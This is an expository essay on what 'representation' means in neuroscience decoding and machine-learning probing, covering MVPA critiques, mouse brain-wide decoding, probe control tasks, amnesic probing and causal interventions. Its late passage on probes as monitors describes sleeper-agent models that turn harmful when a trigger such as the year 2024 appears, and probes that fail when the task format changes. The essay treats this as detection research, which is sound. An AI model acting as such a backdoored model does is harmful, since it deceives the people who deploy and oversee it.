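Kamitani and Tong warned in 2005 that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear classifier could extract almost anything from a region, including information that no neuron could access, and most researchers have since kept to linear classifiers. Defenders of the dictum can cite this precaution, but Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" as well. Linear classifiers will find any weighted combination of readings that separates the conditions, whether or not anything in the brain combines the signals that way. Davis and colleagues (2014) simulated a signal with no distributed pattern, too weak for an analysis of average activity to detect, and found that a classifier could still decode it reliably.

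The fault might lie with fMRI. In *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, Bougou, Vanhoyland and colleagues (2024) instead recorded directly from the brains of three patients with epilepsy, using four small grids of electrodes. The grids were in the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a visual region that responds more strongly to pictures of objects than to scrambled versions of them. The patients saw 54 images, which covered six categories, such as animals and fruit, and nine types of shape. Each category contained one image of each shape type, so an image's shape type could not be used to predict its category, or vice versa.

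Of the 237 recording sites that responded to images, 39 were selective for shape alone and only 8 for category alone. Bougou and colleagues also compared how similar the activity was for each pair of images with people's judgements of similarity. On each of the four grids, the activity followed shape but not category. Linear classifiers still decoded the category from every grid.

The classifiers' success wasn't an artifact of the method. When Bougou and colleagues sorted the images into arbitrary groups, the classifiers performed at chance. A classifier trained on some shapes could still tell the categories apart when tested on others, though less well on two of the grids. The category information probably came from the 114 sites whose response to shape varied with category. One such site carries little information about category, but a weighted sum of many can carry a lot. So the region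 carries information about category in a form that a linear classifier can read, but the classifier's success has little bearing on whether any later neurons read it.

De-Wit and colleagues argue that treating whatever can be decoded as a representation confuses two receivers. In Shannon's theory of communication, a receiver decodes the signal, and in most brain-imaging studies that receiver is the experimenter. Neuroscientists want to know whether the rest of the brain can act as the receiver. De-Wit and colleagues compare two thermostats. In one, the heater is on while current flows through a wire and off when it stops. In the other, each pulse of current turns the heater on if it was off, and off if it was on. Someone who measured only the current could not tell what it signalled, because that depends on how the heater responds. For V1, plausible receivers include the next visual area,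 V2, and MT, an area specialised for motion. If a pattern in V1 makes no difference to any of its receivers, then on this view it isn't information for the brain, however well an experimenter can decode it.

### Is accurate decoding enough?

Motion decoding shows that a region doesn't necessarily represent a feature just because classifiers decode it best there. Most neurons in MT respond to the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion, and V1 has no columns for it. Yet Seymour and colleagues (2009) decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT and its neighbours. Judging by accuracy alone, one would conclude that V1 is the brain's motion area. Wang and colleagues (2014) found that the probable cause is a bias in how V1 and the areas around it respond to different directions. The bias shows up in fMRI signals and is absent from MT.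 Seymour and colleagues drew no strong conclusion, because the two regions might differ in their underlying organisation.

Failure to decode something is also an unreliable sign that the brain does not represent it. Dubois and colleagues (2015) scanned areas of the macaque brain where neurons respond strongly to faces. Recordings from single neurons show that the front-most of these areas distinguishes one individual's face from another's, but a classifier could not recover the identity from the scans, presumably because neurons with different preferences were too finely mixed for voxels to capture the differences. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* adds that the boundary a classifier learns varies from one scanning run to the next, and concludes that MVPA is a poor guide both to what information the brain uses and to where that information is.

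There is a more general reason why decodability cannot locate a representation. Let S be the stimulus, R the output of the retina and V the activity of some later visual area, and suppose that S affects V only by way of R. Someone who already knows R then learns nothing more about S from V, so I(S;V|R), the mutual information between S and V once R is known, is zero. The information that R and V jointly carry about S can be divided up in two ways:

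I(S;R) + I(S;V|R) = I(S;V) + I(S;R|V).

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore

I(S;V) ≤ I(S;R).

This result is the data-processing inequality. In the apple-sorting network, the unit that agreed with ripeness nine times in ten carried 0.531 bits about ripeness. A second unit that copies the first correctly nine times in ten would agree with ripeness on 82% of apples (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and carry only 0.320 bits. No later processing could recover the lost information from the second unit's output.

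An ideal decoder could learn at least as much about a picture from the retina as from the fusiform face area. If decodability showed where the brain represents faces, the retina would be the best candidate. The neuroscientist David Cox, whom Ritchie and colleagues quote, concluded that the problem of vision is one of format, of untangling information the retina already carries.

A linear classifier is far from an ideal decoder, so its accuracy can rise along the visual pathway even though the total information cannot. Researchers can generally decode an object's category much better from the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, than from early ones. This is good evidence of a change in format if the recordings are equally good in both places, but the motion case shows that they may not be. Often accuracy does not differ between areas. In *Measuring Stimulus-Evoked Neurophysiological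 Differentiation in Distinct Populations of Neurons*, a study of the mouse visual cortex, a linear decoder could distinguish scrambled from unscrambled stimuli in most layers and areas.

### Does the pattern matter to behaviour?

A better test compares brain activity patterns with behavior. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) scanned people while they sorted shapes into categories, and compared correct trials with incorrect ones. They reasoned that if a region's information about the category guides the response, the category should be easier to decode from that region on correct trials.

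The category could be decoded from the early visual areas, which are laid out like a map of the visual field, about equally well on correct and incorrect trials. In the LOC, it could be decoded only on correct trials. If being decodable is enough to count as a representation, both regions represent the category. But the information varied with performance only in the LOC, so only the information there is a good candidate for driving the response.

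This improves on decoding alone, but the link is still a correlation. Lapses of attention on some trials could have both weakened the pattern in the LOC and caused the mistakes, even if the response depended on activity elsewhere. It is also unsettled which part of the LOC matters. Williams and colleagues found the link in its rear part and not in the part further forward, on the underside of the brain. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity*, from 2008, used a similar analysis to test whether the patterns matched the similarity people saw between shapes, and found a match in the forward part but not the rear. It attributes the discrepancy to differences in the question and the stimuli, since Williams and colleagues used categories that were easy to tell apart and the later study used subtle differences in shape.

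Ritchie and colleagues accept that a link with behaviour strengthens the case for representation, but deny that it is enough. Activity in V1 can predict whether a person is seeing a visual illusion, although V1 mostly encodes simple features such as orientation. They think that early activity in such cases influences later processing, which then determines the behaviour. The information in a region may correlate with the information the brain uses without being used itself.

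This reply depends on a strict idea of use. Later areas identify objects from signals that pass through V1, so in one sense their processing depends on category information in V1. Ritchie and colleagues count information as used only if it is in a format that later stages read out. Some such restriction seems necessary, because without it the retina would represent every kind of object that a person can recognise by sight.

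Ritchie and colleagues propose that researchers should instead ask whether the structure of the activity predicts behaviour in the way a psychological model says it should. In a standard model of decisions, people respond faster when the evidence is further from the line dividing the categories. Two of the studies they cite, both of which Ritchie worked on, found that people did categorise images faster when the activity patterns were further from the classifier's boundary. It would be surprising if the brain could not read a format that predicts reaction times so well. But a region that merely passes clear signals onwards could also show this relationship, and Ritchie and colleagues do not say that these results are sufficient to show representation, or what would be.

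### Decoding across a mouse brain

The idea that a brain area represents whatever can be decoded from it might survive as a rule of thumb if decoding worked in only a few areas. The largest test so far comes from the International Brain Laboratory. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task and recorded from 279 brain areas with thin probes that detect the firing of individual neurons. A grating appeared on the left or right of a screen, sometimes so faint that the mouse could barely see it, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Correct turns earned water, and wrong turns led to a burst of noise and a short delay. The mice were right on 81% of trials.

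Meshulam and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each of 201 regions. From nearly all of them, they could decode whether the mouse had just been rewarded, and from 163, how fast the wheel was turning. Just before the mouse moved, they could decode its choice from a broad set of regions, including parts of the hindbrain and cerebellum. They could decode which side the grating had appeared on from fewer regions. A companion study, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025), put that number at 40.

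These results are corrected for false positives. Probes drift slowly in the tissue, and slow drift will correlate with anything else that changes slowly. Meshulam and colleagues therefore tested how well the same neural activity predicted made-up sequences of trials, or wheel movements from other sessions and even other mice, and counted only decoding that exceeded this baseline. The activity predicted wheel speeds from other sessions quite well, because mice speed up and slow down in much the same way each time.

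The correction doesn't separate variables that are correlated in the task. The mice were usually right, so the side of the grating and the direction of the turn usually matched. If a region's activity tracked the choice perfectly but didn't respond to the grating, a decoder could still identify the grating's side from it on about 81% of trials. Meshulam and colleagues say that some regions may appear in their decoding map for this reason. They also tested single neurons by comparing trials that differed in only one respect. With choice held constant, the grating's side affected 0.5% of neurons, and with the grating held constant, the choice affected 4%.

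The wide spread could still be real, because tests on single neurons miss weak signals shared among many cells. When Meshulam and colleagues pooled neurons across mice, still holding the other variables constant, activity in 104 regions differed with the side of the grating. Reward is harder to interpret because rewarded mice lick, and activity across the brain rose and fell in step with the licking, about ten times a second. The recordings cannot separate a response to being right from the movements of drinking, so saying that a region represents reward would be a guess even in the thin sense.

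Findling and colleagues looked for something less tied to the senses, the mouse's expectation of where a grating would appear. In their task, the grating appeared on one side 80% of the time for a stretch of trials, then switched without warning to appearing mostly on the other. A mouse that knew which side was currently more likely would have up to 0.278 bits of information about the next grating's side before its retina had received anything. The data-processing inequality still holds, but we can no longer assume that all the information arrives through the eye. The mice did learn from the pattern, choosing correctly on 58.7% of trials when no grating was visible.

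Findling and colleagues tried to decode an ideal observer's expectation from activity between trials, and succeeded in 73 of 242 regions, from the visual thalamus and V1 to motor areas. They used a 5% threshold without correcting for the number of regions, so about 12 of these could be due to chance. A stricter analysis that added imaging data left 58 regions. They then checked whether the activity only reflected the mice leaning or looking towards the expected side. In 38% of the sessions they tested, video of the mouse's body was enough to decode the expectation. But brain activity still predicted the part of the expectation that the video did not, and activity in the early visual areas still predicted the part that eye position did not.

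The signal also predicted the choices mice made when they could see nothing, and it reflected their last five or six choices, not just the last one. So the evidence goes well beyond showing that the signal can be decoded. Findling and colleagues consider the objection that the signal might be better called preparation for movement in motor areas and attention in visual areas. They reply that the name matters less than whether the signal has the properties of an expectation.

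That is fair for a claim in the thin sense. It is less convincing for their conclusion that the results fit a model in which many areas, rather than only a few decision-making areas at the end, combine expectation with sensory evidence. That model requires visual areas to use the expectation signal when they interpret what the mouse sees. Decoding would give the same map if those areas received the signal but their output did not depend on it. *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, a 2024 study that also found expectation signals across the mouse cortex, says that experimenters would have to manipulate the activity to learn whether its presence in early sensory areas is necessary for the animals' choices. Meshulam and colleagues note that experimenters have sometimes silenced regions that seemed to be involved in decisions, and the animals' behaviour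 has hardly changed.

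## What do machine learning researchers mean by "representation", and what does a probe show?

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network exactly and overwrite any of them, whereas experimenters can rarely change activity in a living brain without disturbing much else. Yet for years, most of machine learning's evidence about what internal states represent came from probes, which have the same weakness as decoders in neuroscience. Machine learning researchers also used the word "representation" even more loosely than neuroscientists did.

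In a 2015 article that helped to define deep learning, LeCun and colleagues called its techniques "representation-learning methods with multiple levels of representation". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a representation in this engineering sense as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. In an image classifier, the output of each layer is a representation of the image. Early layers may respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects.

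This usage is harmless as long as the represented content is simply the input. Unless a layer produces the same numbers whatever it receives, its output carries some information about its input. Baker and colleagues describe a loosest level of usage, in which any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of that data. At this level, the activation sense and the thin sense are equivalent, and the claim that a layer represents its input is almost never false. The claim that a layer represents part of speech, however, names one property and could easily be wrong.

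Machine learning researchers often judge a representation by how useful it is to another program. According to Culcu's *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), Bengio, Courville and Vincent defined representation learning as finding transformations of data that make it easier to extract useful information when building classifiers. An engineer might train a large network on one task, freeze it, and then train a small classifier on its activations for another task. By this standard, the activations are a good representation if the small classifier does well, whether or not the original network used the same information. Probing follows the same procedure for a scientific purpose, and some of the confusion about probes probably comes from keeping the engineer's standard of success despite the different purpose.

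Nobody seems to have asked machine learning researchers what they mean by "representation", as Vilarroya and then Favela and Machery asked neuroscientists. The closest study is Culcu's review of papers. Culcu found 27 suitable papers in four databases and, partly for lack of time, analysed five. Three of them treated a network's representations as constructions that depend on its design and training, and none treated them as structures that exist independently in nature. The sample is tiny, and one person did all the coding. Culcu asked whether the structures are real, rather than what a state must do to represent something.

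### What is a feature?

The word "feature" causes more trouble than "representation". In the definition of the thin sense, a feature is a property such as part of speech, so it belongs to the content. Researchers who study the internals of networks often use the word for the vehicle instead. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's blog post, finds both uses within single papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network, but they also described neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features". Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for properties of images, such as the colour red, but also called curve detectors a feature.

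The ambiguity makes it easy to confuse the question of what a network represents (dogs, for example, or just fluffy things) with the question of which part of the network represents it. Someone who says that a network "has a dog-head feature" might mean that the network responds to dog heads, that one of its units does, or that it contains a part whose function is to detect them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, defines a feature as the vehicle, a geometric structure in a network's activations, such as a direction, that is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. This definition is stricter than the thin sense because the structure must affect what the network does, but it includes no condition about error. In practice, researchers usually find candidate features by reading information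 out and test their effects afterwards, if at all. A reader who commented on the blog post found it harder to keep track of this difference, between structures that count as features because of local statistics and those that count because of their impact on the whole computation.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly reserves "representation" for states that encode information in a way the system can exploit. It also repeats the philosopher David Chalmers's complaint that talk of features hides what kind of content is involved. A state might stand for an object (Paris), a property (being a capital) or a whole proposition (that Paris is the capital of France). A probe for "Paris" and a probe for the proposition would support different claims about what a network knows.

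### What goes into a probing experiment

Researchers began to train classifiers on networks' internal vectors around 2015, first on vectors for single words and soon on the hidden layers of translation and vision networks. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, breaks the method into four parts: the original network, the data that trained it, the probe, and the labelled data that train the probe. The simplest kind of probe applies a linear rule to an activation vector h,

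ŷ = softmax(Wh + b),

where training sets the weights W and the offsets b, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A more flexible probe puts one or more hidden layers between h and the prediction. The score depends on all four parts, although people tend to report it as a fact about the network.

A probe's score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. One probe on BERT identified named entities, such as people and places, with 93.5% accuracy, and another identified coarse parts of speech with 92.3%. Always guessing the most common label would score 86.1% on the first task, because most words are not names, but only 31.8% on the second, so the second probe improved far more on its baseline. Many studies also train the same probe on a network with random weights. Belinkov reports that such probes do surprisingly well, so part of any score may not depend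 on what the network has learned.

Researchers have described a good score as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of the information, often without defining these words. Some have also taken it as evidence of how the network does its original task, arguing that a linear probe reveals what the network uses because the probe is too simple to compute the information itself. This is the same inference as the decoder's dictum in neuroscience, and the two fields seem to have been drawn to it independently. Belinkov objects that researchers train the probe after the network and without reference to the network's original task, so a good score doesn't show that the network uses the information for that task.

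### Can the probe learn the task by itself?

The first widely used test of probes addressed the worry that a flexible probe might learn the task from its own training labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the test, using ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Cat", for example, might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these labels from English, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

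| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predicted real parts of speech almost equally well. But the large one can learn nearly any labelling of words, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to keep networks from memorising, did not help consistently. On a second task, finding which word each word in a sentence depends on, a large probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one.

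Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe decoded part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

None of this shows that the information is missing. Most words are usually used as one part of speech, so a vector that identifies the word carries much information about its part of speech and, in the thin sense, represents it. But the sentence itself carries the same information before the network processes it. A memorising probe is also useless for the explanation in Harding's example, where BERT treats "waltzes" as a verb. If "waltzes" is usually a noun, the probe will output "noun" however BERT has processed the word in that sentence.

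*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Pimentel and colleagues, objects that the random tags in control tasks are nothing like language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has one tag, so the best possible solution is to memorise each word's tag. According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues also argue that anyone who wants to know how much information the activations carry should use the most complex probe available, because a better probe sets a tighter lower limit on that information.

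*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a further problem with Hewitt and Liang's measure of selectivity. Its probe scored 74% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. That would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective. The random tags in a control task depend only on which word is present, and the activations encode that, so it is a mistake to attribute the whole control score to the probe, as their method does.

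These disputes are partly about two different quantities, how much information the activations contain and how easy it is to extract. In 2020, Voita and Titov tried to measure ease of extraction with a description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe adds to this length, so its extra accuracy is weighed against its complexity.

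Advice on probing now routinely includes control tasks. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting them, using the simplest probe that works, and repeating the experiment with different random seeds and data splits. Many recent probes also have little capacity to memorise, because their direction is just the average activation over one set of prompts minus the average over a contrasting set. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) builds its directions on different data from the data it scores them on, so the probe's capacity is no longer the main concern. It still compares them with random directions and directions from shuffled labels, because even a random direction will sometimes separate two groups.

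### Networks keep information they do not need

A perfectly selective probe could still mislead, because the information it finds may be irrelevant to the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that knowing the tense would give the networks no advantage. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same number of pairs from the full collection, where tenses varied.

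They then probed the sentence vectors for tense, using new sentences, half of them in the past tense. For one of the networks, the probe scored 82.8% after past-tense-only training and 82.9% after ordinary training. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and did the same for the object. Across four kinds of network, probes identified the useless property 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes can't have done this by memorising words, because the words that revealed the property in their training data did not appear in their test data.

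Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had been trained earlier on a large body of text and already reflected tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the scores fell to between 61% and 71%. But they remained above chance and were still about the same whether or not the property varied in training.

In a toy version without natural language, Ravichander and colleagues had networks decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted a c at a random place after the first letter. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained one. Networks with smaller hidden layers kept less information about the c and did the task just as well.

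Baker and colleagues describe an influential idea in machine learning, that the best representation for a task contains everything relevant to it and nothing else. These networks captured what was relevant well enough, but they also kept extra information because nothing in their training penalised them for it. Ravichander and colleagues tested only small networks of older designs, but this explanation doesn't depend on the design.

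### Removing what the probe finds

If a network uses a property, deleting the information about it should do some damage. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this into a test on BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the part of each activation vector that the probe relied on. For a probe with a single direction w, this means replacing h with

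h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which leaves the vector with no component along w. A new probe can often still find the property from other directions, so they repeated the process until no linear probe could beat guessing. They then let BERT finish its job of predicting words from the altered vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
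|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

With nothing removed, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. The dissociation is clearest in the two rows on phrase boundaries, where a probe could detect where phrases begin and end, but removing that information did not lower accuracy. Removing part of speech lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT's last step relies on something closely tied to part of speech.

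The first row is weak evidence about grammatical role in particular. Removing grammatical role lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 87 points, and Elazar and colleagues conclude that the property is important for word prediction. But the procedure removed 738 directions from vectors that have only 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy nearly as much.

Two details qualify the result for phrase boundaries. In the table, BERT did so well because its input included the word it had to predict. With that word hidden, as it is during training, BERT got 57.7% right. Removing the starts of phrases then lowered the score to 56.9%, and removing the ends lowered it to 56.2%, slightly more than random removal did. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little. The experiment also altered only the vectors that feed the final prediction, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that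 earlier layers may already have used the boundary information.

Their broader conclusion, that probe accuracy is not correlated with importance, has weaker support than the individual cases. It rests on a rank correlation of about 0.09 over six properties, and with so few, only a correlation of about 0.89 or more would be statistically significant. It also uses raw accuracy, which ranks named entities first even though that probe barely beat guessing. Ranking the properties by how far each probe beat always guessing the most common label gives a correlation of 0.77 with the damage from removing them. This is not significant either, and the number of labels may inflate it, since a property with many labels is both harder to guess and takes more directions to remove. The individual cases do show that a property can be easy to decode and nearly irrelevant to the output, but not how often this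 happens. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that networks did tend to make predictions in line with the properties that were easiest to extract by Voita and Titov's measure.

Amnesic probing changed what researchers expect of a probing paper. Barez and colleagues now say that probing alone is not enough to explain how a network works, and they recommend following it with removal or with patching, which means copying activations from one input to another. Removal is also imperfect, because a network may hold the same information in more than one place, and the procedure may delete too much or too little.

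### Decodable without effect, effective without being decodable

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared the two kinds of evidence layer by layer in a vision transformer that counts up to ten black shapes on a grid without error. This kind of network divides an image into patches and keeps one vector, called a token, for each patch. It also has an extra token, called CLS, which it uses to produce its answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the total count from single tokens, and copied tokens from one image into the processing of another to see whether the answer changed.

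Take an image with two objects and a copy from which the second object has been deleted. In the early layers, transplanting the second object's token into the copy changes the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, transplanting the first object's token also changes the answer from 1 to 2, even though that object is present in both images. By then the token must hold some information about the rest of the image, yet a probe cannot recover the total count from such tokens with much accuracy. In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those tokens no longer changes the answer. Similarly, a probe on the CLS token exceeds 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but transplanting that token changes the answer only in the final layers.

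The network reads its answer from the CLS token, so the object tokens cannot affect that answer after the last exchange of information between tokens, even if the count can still be decoded from them. In the middle layers, the CLS token already holds a fairly good count, but Huang and Chang suggest that other tokens are still adding information to it, so a transplanted value does not last.

If moving a middle-layer object token reliably pushes the answer towards the image it came from, the token must carry some information about that image. The linear probe that failed was trained to read the exact count, and further tests suggest that the token holds something rougher. When the original image had three objects and the copy had one, transplanting a single token raised the answer from 1 to 2 and never to 3. The network may be using a signal closer to "there are others", for which nobody trained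 a probe. The probes may also have had too little data. The dataset had only 1,000 images, a quarter of them held back for testing, and each token is a list of 768 numbers, so a probe could easily fit its training examples without learning a rule that generalises. The study covers one network and 20 pairs of images, but it shows that a poor probe score is not good evidence that a network ignores something.

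Larger models show similar mismatches. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which both interpret and generate images, using a separate pathway for each. They gave the models text-only puzzles, some spatial (such as following directions around a grid) and some purely logical. Weakening a single direction associated with image generation reduced accuracy more on the spatial puzzles than on the logical ones, by 16.8 percentage points in BAGEL. Probes could also decode spatial information from the image-understanding pathway, but removing the matching directions there damaged performance in general. Those directions are entangled with much other information, so the experiment can't show whether the model uses the spatial information in them.

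*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a single probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Google. The prompts presented factual statements and told the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe is a direction in the activations of layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones. Given a randomly chosen true statement and a randomly chosen false one, the probe gives the true one the higher score 98% of the time.

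They split the activations into simpler parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a dictionary of 16,384. Researchers usually call these directions features, in the vehicle sense. They then ranked the directions by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change along each would move the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 directions appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Finally, they deleted sets of directions and counted how many answers changed.

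| What Tiwari and colleagues removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| 16 random directions | 0.8% |
| 16 directions to which the model's answer was most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 directions closest to the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 directions high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 directions chosen for alignment with the probe and how active they were | 17.6% |
| The whole probe direction | about 18% |

A larger set of 54 shared directions flipped 27% of answers, compared with 6% for directions that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random directions. The model kept giving well-formed answers, so the flips do not come from a general breakdown. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False" (86 of 90 in one test), as expected if the shared directions carry evidence that a statement is true.

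These results are less stark than the paper's title suggests. The truth probe found something the model uses, since removing its direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers. But the probe's weights alone did not reveal which components affect those answers. Deleting the 16 directions closest to the probe removed more of the activation vector than deleting the 16 shared ones (13.9% of its length against 5.7%) and shifted the probe's own reading more, yet it changed only half as many answers. Choosing directions by how active they were, as well as by their alignment with the probe, worked much better. The advantage of the shared directions was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other. In that test, deleting the shared directions flipped 12.2% of answers, and deleting those that only the probe favoured flipped 8.5%. All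 of these results come from one layer of one model.

### What a probe result does support

A good probe score, with a suitable baseline, shows that the activations represent the property in the thin sense, meaning that they carry information about it in a form that a probe of that type can read. Barez and colleagues list several uses for which this is enough, including generating hypotheses to test by intervention, comparing layers, and checking for sensitive information. The ELMo result shows, however, that the ranking of layers can depend on the measure. Checking for sensitive information matters, for example, if a company shares activation vectors computed from its customers' messages. If a probe can recover someone's ethnicity from them, the privacy problem is the same whether or not the network uses that information.

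Failing to decode a property supports a weaker conclusion than decoding it does. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, since a network cannot use information it does not contain. Barez and colleagues consider it a mistake to infer from a low probe score that a property is absent. The counting network supports their view, because a middle-layer token affected the answer even though its probe did poorly. A negative result is informative only when several kinds of probe all fail despite plenty of data.

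Probes are most clearly useful as monitors. De-Wit and colleagues complained that in brain imaging the experimenter receives the information, not the brain, but in monitoring the experimenter is supposed to receive it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally until its prompt contains a trigger, such as the year 2024, and then switches to harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) made a detector from the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of simple exchanges. In both sets, a user asked an assistant whether it was doing something dangerous, and the assistant answered "yes" in one set and "no" in the other. Although these exchanges included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, the detector separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on the same measure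 on which the truth probe scored 0.98.

That direction can serve as an alarm whether or not the model uses it, as long as the correlation holds in the cases where someone will rely on it. Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sahoo and colleagues in which accurate probes responded to the format of a task rather than to the kind of reasoning they were meant to detect. An alarm with that fault would fail when the format changed. The sleeper agent was a favourable case because its designers had deliberately trained the two modes of behaviour into it, and the activations for the two were so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

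## How can one show that information is used?

A correlation can be enough for an alarm, but to explain why a system does what it does, a researcher needs to know which of the information inside it affects its behavior. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, group the evidence neuroscientists gather for claims about representation into four kinds. Three describe how a brain state relates to the world, and only the fourth concerns use.

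### Four kinds of evidence

Call the feature s, the internal state r and some other feature n. A state has high sensitivity to a feature if it removes most of the uncertainty about it:

sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s).

This is 1 if an observer could always work out the feature from the state, and 0 if the state is no help at all. Researchers usually estimate it from the performance of a decoder. Specificity starts from the same mutual information but divides it by the entropy of the state:

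specificity = I(s;r) / H(r).

To estimate what share of a brain state's variation a feature accounts for, researchers use a model that predicts brain activity from the feature, rather than the feature from brain activity.

The apple-sorting unit, which was either on or off and agreed with ripeness nine times in ten, scores 0.531 on both measures, because ripeness and the unit each have an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose the unit has four levels, so that it also indicates whether an apple is large, and that half the apples are large among both ripe and unripe ones. The unit's entropy rises to 2 bits. Its sensitivity to ripeness is still 0.531, but its specificity falls to 0.266.

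Invariance is the degree to which the state ignores some other feature once the feature of interest is fixed:

invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s).

It matters because features are often correlated. Suppose the two-level unit merely copies colour, so it is on for every red apple and off for every green one, and colour agrees with ripeness on 90% of apples. Another unit responds to smell. It also agrees with ripeness on 90% of apples, but its mistakes are unrelated to colour.

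| Measure | Unit that copies colour | Unit that responds to smell |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to ripeness | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Specificity to ripeness | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Invariance to colour | 0 | 1 |
| Sensitivity to ripeness, with colour held fixed | 0 | 0.450 |

A decoder for ripeness would do equally well on either unit, but the last row distinguishes them. It shows the conditional version of sensitivity, I(s;r|n) / H(s|n), which is the share of the uncertainty about ripeness left by colour that the unit's state removes. The colour unit is always on for red apples, so it cannot help to pick out the few that are unripe. The smell unit removes 45% of the uncertainty that colour leaves.

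This test only works if the experimenter thinks of colour and has apples whose colour doesn't always match their ripeness. If every red apple in the orchard were ripe and every green one unripe, H(s|n) would be 0 and the measure would be undefined. The experimenter would then have to find or breed apples that are green when ripe. Pohl and colleagues point out that a brain may process an unnatural set of stimuli differently from the ones it normally encounters.

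Functionality, the remaining kind of evidence, means that later processes get their information about the feature from this state. The usual sign is that the state causes some behaviour b that depends on the feature. Mutual information cannot establish this causal claim, but Pohl and colleagues describe two statistical patterns that point towards it. In the first, knowing the feature doesn't improve predictions of the behaviour once the state is known, which suggests that the behaviour gets its information through the state. In the second, the state predicts the behaviour even when the feature is fixed. For example, among ripe apples, the network would wrongly reject those for which the unit was off.

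Both patterns could also appear if the behaviour caused the state, or if some other state involved in preparing the behaviour caused it. Pohl and colleagues think that anatomy can sometimes rule this out. Otherwise the researcher has to intervene.

### Switching the unit off

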